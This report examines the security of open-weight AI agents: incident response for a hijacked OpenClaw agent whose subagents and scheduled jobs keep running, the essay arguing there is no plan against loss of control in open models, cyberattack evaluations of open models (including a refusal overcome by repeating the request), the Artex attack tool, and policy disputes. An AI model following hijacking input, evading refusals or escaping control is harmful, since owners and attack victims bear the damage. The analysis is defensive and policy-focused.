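OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises operators to contain the problem, then change credentials, then investigate. Adapted to the wrong payment, the steps might be:

1. Phone the bank, ask it to recall the payment, and revoke the agent's access to the account. The agent can then make no more payments, even if it is still running.
2. Stop the agent, its subagents and any background programs it has started.
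3. Pause all timers.
4. Change the mailbox password and the other keys from a different device, and don't give the new ones to the agent yet.
5. Copy the logs and session transcripts, because restoring the system may erase them.
6. Restore a clean state from before the attack, check the settings, and turn the timers back on one at a time.

The second step can take more than one command. A message such as "stop" ends the current run, but OpenClaw needs a separate command to end background processes. An agent may also have started subagents, additional agents that each handle part of a job. By default, up to eight can run at once. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, they keep working after the agent that started them finishes normally. Sending `/stop` in the chat where the job began cancels them and reports how many it failed to stop, but some other stop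 commands leave them running.

OpenClaw automatically resumes subagents that a restart has recently interrupted. This helps after a power cut, but an owner who restarts OpenClaw to get rid of a hijacked agent may bring back a hijacked subagent. The owner should therefore cancel the subagents before restarting and check the task list afterwards.

Scheduled jobs can cause a similar surprise. OpenClaw's own jobs don't run while the program is off, but they return when it restarts. Jobs in the computer's scheduler, like the one in the AgentLoupe example, run even while OpenClaw is off. The owner therefore has to check both OpenClaw's job list and the computer's scheduler.

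ClawKeeper's plugin can help with the last step. It stores a backup and a digital fingerprint of OpenClaw's settings file and two files of standing instructions, and flags unauthorised changes. Fingerprints are less useful for memory notes, which change every day, so someone still has to read those.

Nobody at the joinery is on call at night, so the first response should be automatic. If a separate program holds the bank key, it can stop forwarding payments after an alert until the owner replies. A false alarm then delays a few bills until morning, which is much less harmful than paying a thief.

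### The privacy cost of full logs

Full logs are valuable to thieves as well as investigators. The joinery's logs would contain customers' letters, suppliers' account numbers and whatever the bookkeeper had written to the agent. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, lists data privacy among the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models. An owner who runs a model locally for this reason loses much of the benefit by sending full logs to an outside monitoring company.

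OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*, which covers sending records to outside monitoring tools, explains that OpenClaw leaves the text of prompts, replies and tool calls out of these records unless the operator chooses to include it. Operators can include each kind of text separately, for example to export what the agent sends to its tools but not what customers write.

Message records reveal who was active and when, even if they leave out the text. If the owner turns them on, OpenClaw replaces account and conversation names with codes. But it stores the key in the same database, so anyone who can read the database can test guesses about who was involved, according to the project.

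OpenClaw also tries to mask passwords and similar secrets in its logs. If an owner adds a custom pattern, such as one for bank account numbers, OpenClaw replaces its built-in patterns for logs and transcripts with the owner's list. Unless the owner copies the built-in patterns into that list, the logs may start to include secrets that OpenClaw used to hide.

Deleting logs quickly limits what a thief can steal, but it can hide the cause of a problem that develops slowly. If the agent wrote a false note in January and acted on it in March, a 30-day record would not include the writing of the note. The owner could delete full conversations after a few weeks but keep a short record of payments and changes to the agent's memory for a year, on a machine that the agent can't write to.

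## Operators who refuse safeguards

The joinery's sandbox, payment limits and logs last only as long as the owner wants them. A careless operator may never turn the sandbox on, or may turn it off to finish a job and forget to turn it back on. Good defaults help here, because careless people tend to leave settings alone. If the agent software comes with an empty list of permitted addresses, the agent stays restricted until somebody changes the list. A hostile operator will change it straight away. Only others can limit that operator's agent: the developer, before publishing the weights; the companies that distribute or run the model; and the banks, mail providers and firms that the agent deals with.

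### The no-plan argument

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, makes a bleak case about such operators. Its subject is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend and nobody can stop it. The essay appeared about a month after the release of DeepSeek R1, which came close to the best closed models. It does not call for a ban on open models. In condensed form, it argues that:

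1. Some operators of powerful models will take no precautions.
2. Nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them.
3. One capable open model is enough to create the danger, however careful other developers are.
4. Worldwide restrictions on open models would be extremely hard to pass and enforce.
5. There is therefore no workable plan for preventing loss of control in open models.

According to the essay, some operators will take no precautions, and ChaosGPT is an example. In April 2023 an anonymous developer told AutoGPT, an early agent program, to "destroy humanity". The agent did no serious damage, but the developer was willing to try. Almost all research on keeping AI under control, according to the essay, is based on the assumption that the operator wants control.

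A commenter who does such research replied that it has to, because nobody else would use the techniques. The commenter also argued that the world is safer if the most powerful developers keep their own models under control, even when others don't, because their models can help defend against the uncontrolled ones. This second argument is convincing only where defence can keep up with attack, which may be true of hacking but not of biological weapons.

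Few people dispute that published weights can't be recalled. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in defence of open models, accepts that they are "beyond the original developer's control". The better replies concern how useful a copy is. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that weights don't come with the computing power to run them. Running thousands of agents takes a great deal of computing power, though getting instructions for a weapon takes very little. The graphics cards needed for one copy of Kimi K3 cost about $1,700 a day, which limits large operations but doesn't limit the fraudster's.

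A copy can also become more useful after release. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024 without the ability to reason at length before answering. By February 2025, according to the same discussion, anyone could add this ability cheaply with a set of 1,000 worked examples. Tests run at release could not have measured what the model would later be able to do.

The claim that one open model is enough met more resistance. Researchers at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research, discussed it with the essay's author in August 2024. Most expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the more capable closed models, leaving time to stop the release of open ones. The essay argues in response that a company might not report what it found, that researchers have not agreed on what would count as serious evidence, and that other developers might publish anyway. Its main example of a release that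 nobody had expected was DeepSeek R1, which failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in one outside test.

Events since then support parts of both positions. Government institutes now test leading open models and publish the results. Moonshot cut some of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that some developers of open models respond to warnings, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

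The essay gives four reasons for pessimism about worldwide restriction. Companies could move their work to countries without rules. Open models were then only about a year behind closed ones, which is less time than most laws take to pass. Weights can also leak. When Meta shared a Llama model with selected researchers in February 2023, a public download appeared within a week. Decades of laws against pirating films and software have not stopped people from copying them. The essay concludes that a real ban would need severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, which it does not support.

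These are mostly reasons governments can't stop people from possessing a file. Training a new leading model is much harder to hide, because it takes many advanced chips and only a few companies can afford it. A government could regulate those companies without searching anyone's computer. One commenter suggested requiring developers to stop publishing weights before models can copy themselves and survive without human help. Every country with a capable developer, including China, would have to agree to this limit, and it wouldn't affect models that are already public.

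The essay's premises support a weaker conclusion than the one it draws. They show that nobody can guarantee that every copy of a model stays within limits, but they don't rule out reducing the number of attacks or the damage. A 2026 sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, has a similar weakness. It argues that nearly all the defences proposed in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fail for open models because they depend on bad actors not having the weights. This is true of filters and account bans, but a bank's delay on payments to new accounts works equally well whether or not an attacker has the weights.

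### What the available models can do

Evaluators have measured cyberattacks better than any other kind of misuse. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran two cyberattack tests on Kimi K3.

One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other test was ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. This time the test included all 41 tasks. Its most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

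| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the US models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The evaluators switched off the US models' filters to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. Criminals can run K3 much as the evaluators did, so the table understates how useful K3 is to them compared with the public US models.

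Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is more informative than its average of 17 steps, because an attacker can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once. AISI, the British partner in the assessment, estimates that one attempt of this length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Kimi K3 costs less per token, so ten attempts would probably cost less than $850. However, ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

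Real networks are in some ways harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its designers built in. According to the assessment, K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many small firms have weakly defended networks.

A common summary of such results is the lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were at the same level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating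 the request a few times overcame the refusal.

*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has models of the same quality. But the lag is a poor measure of the absolute danger, because if closed models improve very quickly, open models six months behind them improve quickly too. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

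Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In another result from Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Even an owner who installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed.

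### Reported misuse

Criminals already use agents for real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to easily obtained attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. Those resellers can supply closed models too, and the NCSC's account does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used closed ones, so it is unclear how much open weights contributed.

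The most widely used attack software was Artex, which its developer published on GitHub in August 2026. Like OpenClaw, it runs a model in a loop with tools, but its tools are for breaking into computers. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex can work with any language model and that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

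Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, lists some of the victims. Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI warns that Artex lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. The alert doesn't identify the models used, so these attacks are evidence of what agents can do for criminals, but not of what open-weight models have added.

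*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk summary by Casper (2025), describes offenders who generate sexual abuse images as preferring open image models because they can run them offline, where there is little opportunity for moderation. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) found underground markets selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services, so their customers don't need to know how to remove a safeguard.

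In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users. According to the NCSC's somewhat less alarming November account, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

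### Controls before and during release

A developer or a government institute can test a model before the public can download it. The test protects the public only if a bad result can delay or prevent the release. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's announced release date for the weights, and Moonshot published them that month. Testing can thus restrain a developer that wants to avoid harm or that the law can stop. A developer can avoid testing by publishing from a country that doesn't require it.

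Evaluators also have to test the kind of model a hostile operator would use, a copy with its refusals removed and perhaps with further training in the dangerous subject. Even then, they may miss abilities that later methods bring out, as in the example of Llama 3 405B.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. This lets it see how people misuse the model and fix flaws while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.AI was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October 2026, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, which suggests the delay lasted less than three months.

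Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a developer gives wider access only after showing that it can manage the risks. The main obstacle, they note, is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Delay therefore stops an attacker who needs a particular model immediately, but does little to hinder one who can wait or use a competitor's model.

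### Controls on distribution and computing power

Sites that host models can remove altered copies. In November 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that lacked safeguards by design. Deleting them, or hiding them from the site's search, would stop people who are curious or have little skill, but would also inconvenience some honest users.

A determined operator can get the same file from another site, a friend or an underground market. Artex, for example, remained available in modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition after its developer removed it from GitHub in October 2026. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, and the FBI expects the true number of installations to be much higher. Large models are harder to share than programs because of their size. Kimi K3, for instance, takes up about 1.5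 terabytes. But the small models that suffice for fraud take up only a few gigabytes and spread almost as easily as software.

Hosts can choose to block harmful requests and close accounts, but their rules and record-keeping vary widely. These measures affect operators who need a large model but can't afford the hardware to run it. Those operators can still move to a more permissive host, use a stolen account or buy access from an illegal reseller.

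Companies that rent out graphics cards are less able to notice misuse because the customer installs the model. They can see how many cards the customer uses and who pays for them, but not normally the prompts. They could check the identity of anyone who rents enough hardware to run a leading model, and respond when police or victims report an attack. Such checks would mostly hinder large operations. An operator can avoid them by using a false identity, renting abroad, owning the hardware or choosing a model that runs on a desktop computer. Inspecting every customer's data would catch more misuse, but would also remove the privacy that leads honest firms to run their own models.

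### Controls at the target

A fraudster's agent eventually needs accounts to send mail and receive money. A mail provider can verify a new customer's identity, limit how many messages the account sends and suspend it when recipients complain. A bank can check who is opening an account and hold a large first payment. These checks stop fraudsters who need to use a few accounts to work fast and at scale.

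A fraudster can get around safeguards by using stolen accounts, paying other people to receive the money, or sending the messages slowly from many accounts. Each method takes money or effort and creates more evidence. For example, attempts to sign in to 2,250 companies are hard to hide from a service that all of those companies use, if the service looks for the pattern.

The people and firms under attack can also protect themselves. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends human approval of payments and automatic containment, in which software isolates a compromised computer without waiting for a person. Automatic containment makes sense against an attacker that needs less than three hours, while payments can usually wait for a person to check them.

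A firm that receives one of the fraudster's invoices can best protect itself by phoning the supplier on a known number before paying a new account. The NCSC's advice on hacking is similarly ordinary. Martin quotes its warning that agents can find in minutes "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" that might have gone unnoticed for years. A firm can delete old keys, install updates and limit what each account can access.

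Such measures mainly stop attackers who look for easy targets, who account for most of what the NCSC has seen. They are less effective against new flaws or the kind of gap that Epoch AI found in Firefox updates, and future attack software may be harder to detect. The measures also depend on millions of separate organisations adopting them. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

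### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026 the AI industry argued publicly about how far governments should restrict open weights. According to Anthropic, reports had suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories. They include NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Together AI, Nous Research and OpenClaw, all of which benefit when people use open models. Google also signed, and OpenAI signed later, although both sell closed models.

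Most of Microsoft's letter is about economics. Open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, create competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. On safety, it grants that modified versions are hard to trace but argues that a ban would be the wrong response, for three reasons:

- Attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses.
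- Many outside researchers can examine an open model, discover its flaws and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The letter asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried most that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the US, which they could do without publishing any weights. His second concern was misuse and loss of control, where he thought open models might be riskier than closed ones because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He argued that banning American companies from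 using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei instead proposed that the US stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and prevent smuggling. He also wanted the US to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large amounts of a competitor's output. His third proposal was mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would work only if even the Chinese government took part, which he thought possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

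The letter and Amodei both opposed a ban, and they differed mostly in emphasis on distillation. The letter defends it as a common technique but accepts targeted laws against unlawful copying. Their more important disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in supports the letter's side. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. The answer may well differ between cybersecurity and biology, in which case neither a general defence of open weights nor a general restriction on them would be right.

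The other real difference is timing. If governments wait for demonstrated harm before they act, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers. Tests before release avoid this problem but may hold back models that would have done no harm. Amodei has the better argument because releasing weights is irreversible. However, he does not explain what should happen when an open model fails the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because the company supports open models without dangerous capabilities, although the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers can't publish the weights of models that fail, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on the most capable open models.

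Neither document offers much against an operator who already has a capable model and has removed its refusals. Chip controls and tests affect future models. For existing ones, the letter relies on better-equipped defenders.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the developer. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Those that publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the technical documentation requirements. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

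A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to add safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and warn the people who will build on it.

A company that only hosts another developer's model does not take on these duties. The Act's main requirements for operators concern uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It does not class the joinery's invoice payments as high-risk.

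Özcan and colleagues found that the US had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open-weight models in July 2025. An order by President Biden had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary. A year later, Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it places no comparable duties on hosts or operators.

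Many of the open-weight models that agents use come from China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models. The rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities.

Laws against fraud and computer intrusion apply to operators in all these places, whichever model they use. The police still have to find out who ran the agent. If the fraudster ran the model at home, no AI provider has account details or request logs to give the police, so they would probably start with the mailbox that sent the invoices and the bank account that received the money.
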